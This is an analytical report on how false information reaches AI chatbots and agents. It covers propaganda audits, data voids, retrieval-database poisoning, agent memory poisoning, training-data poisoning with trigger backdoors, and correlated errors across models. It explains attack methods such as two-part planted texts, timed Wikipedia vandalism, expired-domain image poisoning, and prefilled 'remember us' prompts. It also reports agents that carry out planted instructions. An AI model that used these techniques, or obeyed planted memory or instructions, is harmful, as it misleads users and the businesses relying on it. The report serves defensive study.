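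The results also depend on how an audit counts answers that give no judgement. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares audits of false news claims in general, many of them unrelated to foreign governments. The share of answers repeating a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Non-responses fell from 31% to zero as chatbots gained live search and stopped declining to answer, so debunks must have risen from 51% to 65%. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) uses a "fail rate" that adds false answers and non-responses together. By that measure the chatbots improved, from 49% to 35%, although a user who would rather get no answer than a false one was worse off.

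Comparing two single months is also unreliable, because results can change a lot from one month to the next. NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated false claims 20% of the time in July 2025 and 35% of the time a month later.

### Grooming or data voids

Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite Pravda because of data voids. If grooming had worked, they reason, Pravda links would appear in answers to all kinds of questions about Russia, including those on the network's most heavily promoted themes. Instead, the links appeared when questions were so specific that few reputable pages addressed them. A user is misled only if they ask a very specific question about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards also fail. The researchers add that exaggerating the threat can help the Kremlin, since Russian campaigners overstate their own influence to justify their budgets. The ISD test,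 which covered major aspects of the war, supports their argument about Pravda itself. Its 300 answers contained only two links to the network, and most of the Russian sources were from outside it.

The study is small. Its 416 answers come from 13 prompts on a single day, and repeating each prompt eight times gives little evidence of how chatbots would handle other prompts. Nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot.

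NewsGuard's best reply is that people often create data voids deliberately. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, gives the example of Jepp Hansen, a supposed Danish pilot whom Russian state media reported killed in Ukraine in January 2025. Hansen didn't exist, so no newspaper had written about him. The first pages about his death were all false, and several chatbots repeated the story. Every invented event starts out in a data void like this one, and whoever invents it can publish first. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) used the same method in an experiment with 56 made-up claims, such as that small aircraft are always red. ChatGPT wrote a web page supporting each claim. The aircraft claim was tied to a real air show to make it look like breaking news.

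Sadeghi also argues that counting Pravda links understates the problem. In May 2025, some chatbots no longer cited Pravda but still repeated the same narratives from other Russian propaganda sites. The Misinformation Review study used only English, but Pravda also publishes in languages that have few competing news sources. Testing by The Times and a Nordic research group found chatbots especially likely to cite Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish and the Scandinavian languages.

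The two explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Sadeghi agrees that chatbots handle well-covered events reliably, and cites the Bucha massacre, which every chatbot NewsGuard tested except DeepSeek correctly blamed on Russia. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids, but doubt that Pravda does so, because it translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, including stories that Western media also cover. That is a good argument against careful targeting, but a network that publishes 3.6 million articles a year will fill many data voids even if it doesn't target them.

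### What the 2026 tests favour

The NPR test gives some support to each side. An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. About three-quarters of the chatbots' answers met all three criteria. Abu-Fadel reports that 12 of the 180 met none, so about 33 met only some. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. It mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

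This makes the result easier to reconcile with NewsGuard's own figures. About 25% of answers in the NPR test did not fully debunk the claim, and Lin and Blachez found that chatbots repeated 24% of claims in English that same month. The close match is partly luck, because the tests used different claims and chatbots, but both suggest that chatbots handle roughly one in four questions about fresh state propaganda badly. Most of the bad answers in the NPR test challenged the claim at least in part, and only about one in fifteen answers did not challenge it at all. The sceptics were therefore right that outright repetition is uncommon, at least in English, but the problem does go well beyond a handful of odd prompts, as NewsGuard argued.

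Eight of the 11 chatbots did worse in Mandarin than in English, and on claims about Taiwan the rate in Mandarin reached 38%. Mistral's assistant told an English-speaking user that there was no credible evidence that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. Asked in Mandarin, it said they had, and cited Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Lin and Blachez tested some systems that were old by July 2026, including Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, so the overall rates may be somewhat too high for current products.

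In the NPR test, search engines failed on 18 of 120 result pages (15%), compared with 7% of chatbot answers. NPR counted a page as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, which favours the search engines because a page with one good link among several false ones passed. But one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have raised their failure rate. The chatbots and search engines pointed to state-controlled or state-aligned sites about equally often, so the chatbots' advantage probably came from how they judged the pages they found. Anthropic's Claude was a partial exception, as state-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where it failed to debunk a claim.

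The AI summaries above search results did worse than chatbots or ordinary links, although they still debunked most of the narratives. Google's appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed. Someone who searches on Bing may therefore get a worse answer than a chatbot would give, even though they didn't choose to use AI.

Google objected that such questions are rare and don't represent normal use. It may be right, but there is little public evidence on how often people ask chatbots about claims like these. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies should provide aggregated data on how people use chatbots, which could show how often people ask the questions that chatbots get wrong.

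## Poisoned databases and agent memory

When an agent searches the web, the search engine can return many other pages instead of propaganda. A company's document store contains far fewer alternatives to a false text, and an agent's memory may contain no alternative to a false note.

### How an agent searches a document store

Many RAG systems search by meaning instead of by keyword. Before anyone asks a question, a model called an encoder converts every text in the store into a vector, a long list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. Texts about similar things get similar coordinates. When a question $Q$ arrives, the system converts it too and scores each text $T$ against it:

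$$S(Q,T) = f_Q(Q) \cdot f_T(T)$$

Here $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders for questions and texts. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The system then places the $k$ highest-scoring texts in the model's context.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and the bakery's question about whether supplier A has a valid certificate has the vector (0.8, 0.6). The certifier's notice that the certificate lapsed, at (0.6, 0.8), scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The bakery's parking rules, at (−0.6, 0.8), score 0. A planted note that repeats the question's wording and says the certificate is valid, at (0.8, 0.6), scores 1.00 and ranks first. The score measures how close two texts are in subject, so a true statement and its opposite can rank next to each other.

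### PoisonedRAG

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) identifies two conditions a planted text must meet to change an answer. Under the retrieval condition, the text must score high enough to be among the $k$ texts the model reads. Under the generation condition, it must lead the model to the attacker's chosen answer when it is the only text the model reads.

These conditions can conflict, because a text that only repeats the question will rank near the top but contain no answer. The team therefore built each planted text from two parts, one for each condition. When the attacker knows nothing about the encoder, the first part reuses the question's wording and the second is a short false passage written by a language model.

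The experiment tested PaLM 2, a Google model now several generations old, on 100 questions from each of three public collections. The attack planted five texts per question in a system that retrieved five. Comparing the full attack with each part alone shows how much each condition matters.

| Collection (number of texts) | Measure | Question only | False passage only | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
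| Natural Questions (2.7 million) | Planted share of retrieved texts | 100% | 48% | 96% |
| | Attacker's answer given | 3% | 69% | 97% |
| HotpotQA (5.2 million) | Planted share of retrieved texts | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| | Attacker's answer given | 6% | 100% | 99% |
| MS MARCO (8.8 million) | Planted share of retrieved texts | 100% | 36% | 89% |
| | Attacker's answer given | 2% | 57% | 91% |

The middle column is the most relevant to ordinary misinformation because its passages were false statements on the right subject, with nothing added to improve their ranking. They still produced the wrong answer most of the time.

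The size of the database gave little protection, even though only about one in every 536,000 texts in the smallest collection was planted. The system reads only the five texts closest to the query, so millions of texts on other subjects can't displace a planted one. Only good texts on the same subject can, so a data void is as dangerous in a private database as on the open web.

The full attack used five planted texts to fill five retrieval places, and 89% to 100% of what the model retrieved was false and mostly consistent. The results are good evidence of how easily planted texts get retrieved, but much weaker evidence of what a model does when it retrieves a false text alongside true ones.

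### One planted text instead of five

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later showed that an attacker could manipulate answers on several collections with only one planted text per question. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, reran PoisonedRAG on two of the original collections with Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. On HotpotQA, 96 of 100 responses contained the attacker's answer with five planted texts, and 60 did with one.

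Even 60 is too high because they, like Zou and colleagues, counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the response, including in a sentence that rejected it. When a second model judged whether each response endorsed the false answer, the count fell from 60 to 35, with another 9 uncertain. On Natural Questions it fell from 64 to 42. Their figures imply that at least 13 of the 100 HotpotQA responses contained the false answer when nobody had planted anything.

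This flaw probably matters less for the original results. Zou and colleagues checked some of their counts by hand, and for the version of the attack in the table above, the hand counts differed from the original ones by at most five percentage points. A model that reads only false texts is also unlikely to mention the false answer without giving it as its own.

The wording of a single text also matters, but the most effective wording depends on the model. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) tested a text that names the correct answer, denies it and explains why the false one is better. They tried it on eight models from four vendors. It beat four earlier single-text attacks on Mistral 7B, but other attacks did better on some of the other models. The false article in the Synthetic Web experiment used the same technique when it called the true figure "widely misreported".

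Newer models resist these attacks more often, but not reliably. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), attacks succeeded in 7 of 15 scenarios with GPT-5.3, 9 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 with Llama 4.

The same work found that adding keyword search to vector search can stop some attacks. The system retrieved one attack's planted documents together 38% of the time when it searched by vectors alone, and never when it also searched by keyword. That attack depended on the geometry of the vectors. A planted text that reuses the question's own words would also match a keyword search, so this change may do little against the simple version of PoisonedRAG.

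### Can the attacker write to the store?

All these experiments start with the false text already in the store. An attack on a real system has to get through one more step:

$$\Pr[\text{success}] = \Pr[\text{stored}] \times \Pr[\text{retrieved} \mid \text{stored}] \times \Pr[\text{believed} \mid \text{retrieved}]$$

PoisonedRAG assumes the attacker's texts are already in the database, so its 97% is the success rate once they are stored. If an attacker could get the texts stored only one time in ten, the same attack would succeed about 10% of the time.

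The assumption is more reasonable for some stores than for others. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, a review of attacks on agents, list the ability to change a store as a typical precondition for poisoning it. They separate stores built from open wikis and forums from closed ones, which take an insider to poison. Anyone can try to poison an open store, and Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. An edit still has to survive until the store's owner collects the page.

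A closed store is harder to reach, and an employee who can alter it may have easier ways to do damage. But an outsider can sometimes get a false claim into the store without having access to it. If supplier A emails the bakery a brochure with the old certificate in it, and someone files the brochure with the other supplier documents, the bakery has put the false claim in its own store. The same thing happens with memory when the agent itself saves a false claim it was given.

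### What an agent remembers

An agent's context disappears when a session ends, so anything it needs later has to go into long-term memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of memory. Agents save facts, such as a user's preferences or a company's policies, and records of past tasks and their outcomes. Some also save procedures, which they follow when a similar task comes up.

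An agent may save something to memory because the user, or a document it is reading, tells it to. The developer may also have given it standing instructions to keep anything that seems useful. When a conversation gets too long for the context, the agent condenses it and may store the summary. Some agents also turn a finished task into a reusable procedure without being asked. Only the first way requires a command to save a particular item, so a false statement can get into memory just by looking useful.

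Agents also differ in when they read their saved memory. HERMES, an agent from Nous Research, loads its memory at the start of every session. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, reads its memory only when it runs a memory search.

A false entry can outlast its source because the agent usually saves the claim without the evidence. Suppose the bakery's agent reads supplier A's website in March and saves the note "supplier A is certified". In September it relies on that note to order bags. The website is no longer in its context, and if the note has no source or date, it looks the same as something the baker said. Even if A had corrected its website in April, the note would still be wrong. Dash and colleagues write that current systems have no robust way of tracking where stored entries came from.

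Truong-Le and colleagues classed 34 of their 284 attacks (12%) as memory and RAG poisoning, and found that 31 of the 34 take effect only when the agent retrieves or recalls the planted material. The definition nearly guarantees this high proportion, because the class includes only attacks that could not work without corrupting a memory or store, and stored text does nothing until the agent reads it. Still, a test confined to one session will miss most of these attacks. The 12% reflects what researchers have published and doesn't measure how often attacks happen.

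### Planting a memory

Chen and colleagues' AgentPoison (2024) applied database poisoning to agents. As Truong-Le and colleagues describe it, the attacker inserts content into the collection an agent searches, and when a later request matches that content, the agent retrieves it and can be diverted from its task. Dash and colleagues object that the attacker needs direct access to the memory, which few outsiders have.

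In MINJA, a 2025 attack, the attacker only has to send the agent ordinary messages, and the agent saves the misleading exchange as experience to draw on later. According to *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), MINJA's creators reported planting the entry over 95% of the time and completing the whole attack over 70% of the time on most datasets, but largely in idealised settings. *MemPoison* (2026) points out that the attacker has to write a separate text for each question whose answer they want to corrupt. It also argues that the attack is harder against agents that save only selected information, and aims to design one that survives this selection.

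*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) raises the more basic objection that talking to someone else's agent would require that person's login. This is a good argument about personal assistants, but a weaker one about, say, a customer-service agent that keeps one memory for everybody who writes to it.

Dash and colleagues tested an attacker who could not access the agent's memory directly or talk to the agent, and could only supply material that the agent would read during a task, such as a web page or an email. They ran 3,240 test cases on OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. For each attack, they checked whether the agent saved the planted material and, if so, whether it affected the agent's response in a later session.

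| What the planted material contained | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: later effect, if saved | HERMES: saved | HERMES: later effect, if saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order to remember something | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| An order that takes effect when the user agrees to something | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| The same message, repeated many times | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| A plausible false fact, with no order | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
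| A false record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| A task that leads the agent to save a bad procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58% | 62% |

The plausible false fact is the closest to plain misinformation. Multiplying the two rates gives the chance that it enters memory and later changes what the agent does, which is about 0.5% for OpenClaw and 27% for HERMES. Both agents used the same model, so the difference must come from how they handle memory. HERMES saves more freely and loads what it saved without searching for it. These features also help an agent on long projects, so weakening its memory would make it less useful for them.

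Repetition worked especially well on HERMES because an agent condensing a long conversation treats a repeated message as important. Similarly, reprints of one news report swayed models' answers in the experiments on conflicting sources.

These rates are a rough guide to real use. For web pages, emails and Slack messages, the team gave the agent the planted text directly, so the attack didn't depend on the agent finding it. But they also told the agent that the text was untrusted external data, which should have made the attack harder.

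Commercial assistants can also save planted memories. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), the attack created the intended memory in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT-5.4, 24 of 25 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22 of 25 on Kimi K2.6. The memory's later effect depended on the request. In one set of tests, on how models responded to users, the attack succeeded from start to finish for 41% to 74% of requests related to the planted memory, depending on the model, and for at most 1% of unrelated ones. For actions, the success rate on related requests varied more, from 3% to 66%. A false note about suppliers may well affect an agent's next order, but it is unlikely to affect a flight booking.

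### What happens to a planted memory over time

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed planted memories for longer. They added one malicious instruction to one tool result, usually in the agent's first session, then gave the agent further tasks in office work, travel, banking or Slack. They repeated this with five memory systems, mainly using GPT-5.6 Luna.

Four of the systems stored some version of the instruction in at least about 98% of runs. The fifth, Mem0, did so in 61%, perhaps because it extracts short facts from each session and drops the rest. Storage rates did not reliably predict harm. Graphiti almost always stored the instruction but retrieved it in only 33% of later tasks, compared with 90% for A-MEM. Graphiti keeps a fairly full record of each session, but its search returns short facts about how things are related, which can omit the planted text.

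Agents carried out the instruction in 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. When Yang and colleagues had another model tailor the instruction to each system, the range was 9% to 46%.

A planted memory can also reproduce. If the agent recalls the instruction, follows it and saves a record of doing so, its memory then contains two entries that support the same behaviour. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such entries can make an instruction look like an established requirement. This is the same problem as with copied sources, except that the agent makes the copies itself. In A-MEM, 40% of the later sessions that retrieved the original instruction or a descendant of it retrieved at least one descendant, and tailoring raised this to 63%.

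The effect was much weaker in a version of the test where the agent's memory already held about 48 harmless conversations when the planted instruction arrived. Agents then followed the tailored instruction in 0% to 5% of later tasks, mainly because having so many other memories made it less likely to be retrieved. With Letta, the rate was 0%, compared with about 15% in a similar test without the earlier conversations. Tests that start with an empty memory therefore probably overstate the danger to an agent that someone has used for months. But a low rate per task can still add up. With Memora, the agent followed the instruction in only about 5% of tasks, but did so at least once in 45% of runs.

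MemoryDojo plants commands, so its rates may not hold for false facts. Unlike a command, which calls for the same action each time, a false fact about a certificate matters only when somebody asks about suppliers.

### Companies that ask to be remembered

Many websites now have a button that offers to summarise the page with AI. Microsoft (2026) found companies using these buttons to insert favourable statements about themselves into assistants' memories. Clicking one opens the reader's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted source or favour it in future conversations.

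Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All of the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools for making the buttons are advertised as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

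An attacker can reach somebody else's assistant this way without direct access to it, because the user delivers the message by clicking. The assistant receives the message as the user's own request, so even a system that treats instructions in web pages as untrusted may follow it.

The planted entry usually creates a bias toward a source rather than stating a false fact, and that bias can affect the answer to every later question on the subject. An assistant whose memory favors a particular health site may cite it on medicines the original page never mentioned. Microsoft adds that the assistant may treat the site's comment section, where anyone can write, as reliable too.

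Microsoft doesn't say how many of the 50 requests succeeded. It reports that their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier after clicking such a button is hypothetical. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* gives better evidence that agents in use are vulnerable in general. It reports that the company's security testers saw memory poisoning "at high frequency" during a year of attacking deployed agents, though it gives no rates.

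Most assistants let users see and delete saved memories. Microsoft recommends that users check for entries they don't remember creating, which should catch a paragraph of marketing copy. A short note that the user trusts a certain website is harder to spot, because it looks like a preference the user might once have mentioned.

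## Attacks on the foundations many agents share

A false note in the bakery agent's memory misleads one bakery. If the same falsehood gets into a popular model's training data, or into a reference site that thousands of agents consult, every customer who checks supplier A's certificate may get the same wrong answer.

The damage an attack on a shared foundation can do depends on its reach, correlation and persistence. Reach is the number of agents that depend on whatever the attacker altered. Correlation is the tendency of those agents to fail on the same question in the same way, so that asking a second agent doesn't expose the error. Persistence is how long the falsehood lasts, which depends on how hard it is to find and remove.

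| Shared layer | Who can write to it | Who depends on it | How long a falsehood may last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone whose page a crawler collects | Every model trained on the collection | As long as developers use the collection or the models trained on it |
| Base model | Its developer, and people who supply data for later training | Every product built on the model | Until the product moves to a corrected version |
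| Reference sites and search indexes | Volunteers, for a wiki; anyone with a web page, for an index | Any agent that searches | Often minutes or hours on a wiki, possibly days in an index |
| Registries of tools and skills | Developers who publish there | Any agent that installs or calls the tool | Until the registry removes it and users update their copies |

Attackers often have to trade speed against persistence. A false edit to a wiki article can reach agents within minutes but may be gone in an hour. Poisoned training data has no effect until somebody releases a model trained on it, but the effect can then last as long as the model does.

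### Getting false text into training data

Research on poisoning had mostly assumed that the attacker's material was already in the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an attacker could get it there.

One attack targets large collections of captioned images. Publishers usually distribute these collections as lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures later. In the meantime, some of the domain names expire, and whoever buys them can choose which pictures appear with the old captions. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million images, for $60.

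The team bought six expired domains for each of ten collections and logged the requests without serving any pictures. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also trained an image model on their own copy of LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. The attack made the model misclassify the targeted picture 60% of the time. They searched two of the collections for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none.

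The other route is to poison text. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying the live site and instead publishes snapshots, which many developers train on. At the time of the study, snapshots of the English edition were started on the 1st and 20th of each month, and articles were copied in a fixed order. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when a given article would be copied. A vandal who edits the article just before then gets the edit into the snapshot, where it stays even if a volunteer soon reverts it on the live site.

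The researchers estimated that 6.5% of such edits would end up in the snapshot. The paper describes this as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, but reaching that share would mean editing every article, and Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried. An attacker who targets a single article has about a one in fifteen chance per attempt and can try again at the next snapshot. For editions in other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Smaller editions were often easier to poison because the timing of their snapshots was more predictable. The researchers calculated these figures without editing any articles.

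Comments under web pages offer a much broader route. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that planted text would get from a comment section into a training set:

$$\Pr[\text{included}] = \underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{crawler's text includes them}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes the filters}} \approx 0.0013$$

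The first number comes from 181,857 pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most of the text in several open training sets. For the other two, the team replaced real comments in saved pages with planted text and ran the pages through one open developer's software. The result, 0.13% of pages, is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in that developer's training set. Advertisements failed the same test because the crawler doesn't save their text.

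An attacker could do better than 0.13% by skipping pages that have no comment section. On the remaining pages, a comment's chance of reaching the training set is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, so getting 250 comments in would take about 6,300 posts instead of roughly 190,000 attempts on random pages. But many sites would block automated posts, and Graf and colleagues did not measure how many. Companies that keep their filters secret may also remove more of the comments.

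### How many documents it takes

The number 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier work had measured poisoning as a percentage of the training data, and the study tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters instead. If a fixed percentage were necessary, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to plant more poisoned documents.

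The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The aim was to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only the trigger activates. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until someone used the phrase, then produce gibberish.

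The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text for the largest models and 0.0035% for the smallest. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

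This is strong evidence about backdoors, but it doesn't show that 250 web pages can teach a model a falsehood. Hardly any other text shows what should follow an unusual trigger phrase, whereas the web contains a lot of text about a well-known company that could counteract a false claim about it. The figure of 250 may therefore be a better guide to data voids than to familiar subjects. The poisoned documents were also long, at about 1,680 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), while the comments in the study by Graf and colleagues averaged about 38 words. Nobody has shown that 250 comments of that length would be enough.

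Alber and colleagues (2025) added ordinary medical falsehoods, written by AI and with no trigger, to the Pile, a popular public training set. According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where the team works, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm. A review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, puts the effect at a 4.8% increase in harmful answers to adversarial prompts. The increase is fairly small, but standard benchmarks failed to detect it.

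The team had more success with a check that compares a model's statements with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation, although about a fifth of what it flagged was harmless. This works in medicine because experts have already compiled the facts, but no such database exists for most of what agents look up, including which packaging firms are certified.

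### What survives later training

Before releasing a model, developers put it through post-training, which uses example conversations and human preferences to turn it into an assistant. Poisoned web pages would matter much less if post-training removed whatever an attacker had planted. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it does, but they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, one that made a model switch from English to German.

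The evidence is mixed on whether planted preferences survive post-training. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) found that product preferences and false factual comparisons did. Graf and colleagues ran a similar test on models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using text that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. When this text made up 0.1% of the training data, the largest model preferred the promoted name 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Post-training on clean conversations shrank that gap from 19 points to 2.6. The smallest model kept more of the planted preference, with its gap shrinking from 18.6 points to 7.4.

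Backdoors in agents showed the opposite trend, becoming stronger as the models grew. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch and turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data, at a rate of 0.1%, so that a trigger would make the agent run a command the attacker chose. The backdoor survived clean post-training, and ordinary tests of the agents' abilities did not reveal it.

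Part of the difference may come from measurement. Hu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent misbehaved in at least one of 32 attempts. This is a suitable measure for an attacker who gets many chances, but it gives a higher figure than an average would. The trigger's absence from clean post-training may also matter, because the model doesn't learn to respond to it differently. A preference for Citroën, by contrast, could affect many ordinary answers, and post-training may correct it in the process. If that is the reason, plain misinformation should be easier to remove than a backdoor, but neither team compared the two in the same models. The models in both studies were also far smaller than those behind commercial agents.

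Developers can also try to correct a falsehood by training the model on the truth. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found that this can correct a model's answers without correcting the decisions that depend on them. They trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", then had them play a guessing game. The game has eight city cards, and the model answers seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital is among four of them. A fixed rule then uses the answers to pick a card, so the pick can change only if the answers change.

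When asked directly, the eight poisoned models favoured the false capital 96% to 100% of the time. In the game, however, they picked it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on the truth. Their overall accuracy fell by more, 3.3 to 26.4 points, because mixed-up answers often led to a city that was neither the true capital nor the planted one.

Tian and Rizoiu then retrained one poisoned model on the correct capitals. It preferred the true answer on at least 96% of direct questions, but its accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly worse than picking a card at random. A model that had never learned the falsehoods scored 88.4% after the same retraining. In this experiment, false statements had replaced the true ones in the poisoned model's training data. When a model was instead trained on both, which is closer to what happens on the web, its accuracy in the game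 after correction was 82.7%.

Their other experiment used real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Models trained on the posts wrote about arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 for models trained on neutral text. Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the number 183, so a developer who searched for it would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

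To find out whether the number or the wording had taught the models the false story, the researchers varied each separately. Passages that mentioned "arrests for arson" led to the false story in 58% of answers, even when they gave the correct number, 24. Passages that gave the number as 183 but correctly described charges never led to it. The posts made up 1.76% of the text in that round of training, a large share, so the experiment is better evidence of what a model retains than of how easily a few posts could influence it.

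### When different agents make the same mistake

Training a large model costs so much that many agents are built on the same few. Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, call this "foundationality": many systems in use have similar or identical learned components. Similar agents may cooperate more easily, but they are also prone to correlated failure, in which many systems fail together from a shared cause. For example, the same jailbreak often works on different models.

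Suppose ten agents each check supplier A's certificate, and each is wrong 5% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is

$$0.05^{10} \approx 10^{-13}$$

or about one in ten trillion. If all ten rely on one source and are wrong whenever it is, the chance is 0.05, or one in 20.

Most real cases fall between these two, but even a small shared cause makes a large difference. Let $s$ be the chance that the shared source misleads everyone, and $e$ the chance that an agent makes a mistake of its own when the source is right. Then

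$$\Pr[\text{all ten wrong}] = s + (1-s)\,e^{10}$$

With $s = 0.01$ and $e = 0.04$, each agent is still wrong about 5% of the time, and only a fifth of its errors come from the source. But all ten are now wrong together about once in 100 cases. Adding another ten agents would hardly change that, because the chance that all ten make their own mistakes at once is already close to zero.

The bakery would take the same answer from ten agents as confirmation. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* calls the problem "monoculture collapse" and warns that a shared failure looks the same as successful corroboration. Anwar and colleagues ask whether prompting each agent with a different personality would make them diverse enough. That seems unlikely to help against a planted falsehood, since every copy of the model would still have learned it.

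Using models from different companies should help more, but their mistakes overlap too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used public leaderboard data to compare pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, on questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

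Shared errors make voting among models less useful than it looks. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right on more than 99% of questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

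Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. That is well above the range of 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper gives as typical for human forecasters, although the human range comes from earlier research, so the exact ratio means little.

Shared training data is only one possible reason for these overlaps. Models can also miss the same questions because the questions are tricky or the test is flawed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined questions that all or nearly all of 37 models had failed, and found cases where the models agreed because the test was flawed. Such flaws would inflate the correlation most for the best models, because faulty questions make up a larger share of their few recorded errors. The studies also measure mistakes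 that arose without an attacker. They show that models from different companies can't be assumed to err independently, but not how often a planted falsehood would reach all of them. It could reach several at once if their developers trained on the same poisoned pages from Common Crawl.

Correlated judgements can do harm even when no claim is false. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen independently at random, the share would have been $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%. Some of the applicants with no interviews were probably a poor match for the job, which was the same at every firm. But anyone the models underrated for a bad reason would have had little chance of finding a firm that disagreed.

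### Reference sites and search indexes

An attacker may not need to touch a model's training. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that for tools that retrieve documents or act as agents, attacks at the time of use are often more pressing than poisoned training data. Its argument is about prompt injection, but false information on a live web page also works immediately.

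Wikipedia, the most cited site in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit of AI search, is an obvious target because anyone can edit most of it. Carlini and colleagues found that volunteers make about half their reversions within five minutes and 90% within a day. If 1,000 agents consult an article evenly over a day, a false edit that lasts five minutes reaches three or four of them, and one that lasts an hour reaches about 42. These times cover only edits that somebody caught, and a false edit plausible enough to go unnoticed would reach all 1,000 agents every day.

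Outsiders can add content to a search index indirectly, by publishing pages for it to collect, as the marketers and propagandists in earlier examples did. One well-placed page can reach agents from several companies if those companies buy their results from the same search engine. An AI product can go on citing the page for days after its removal, as Doubao did.

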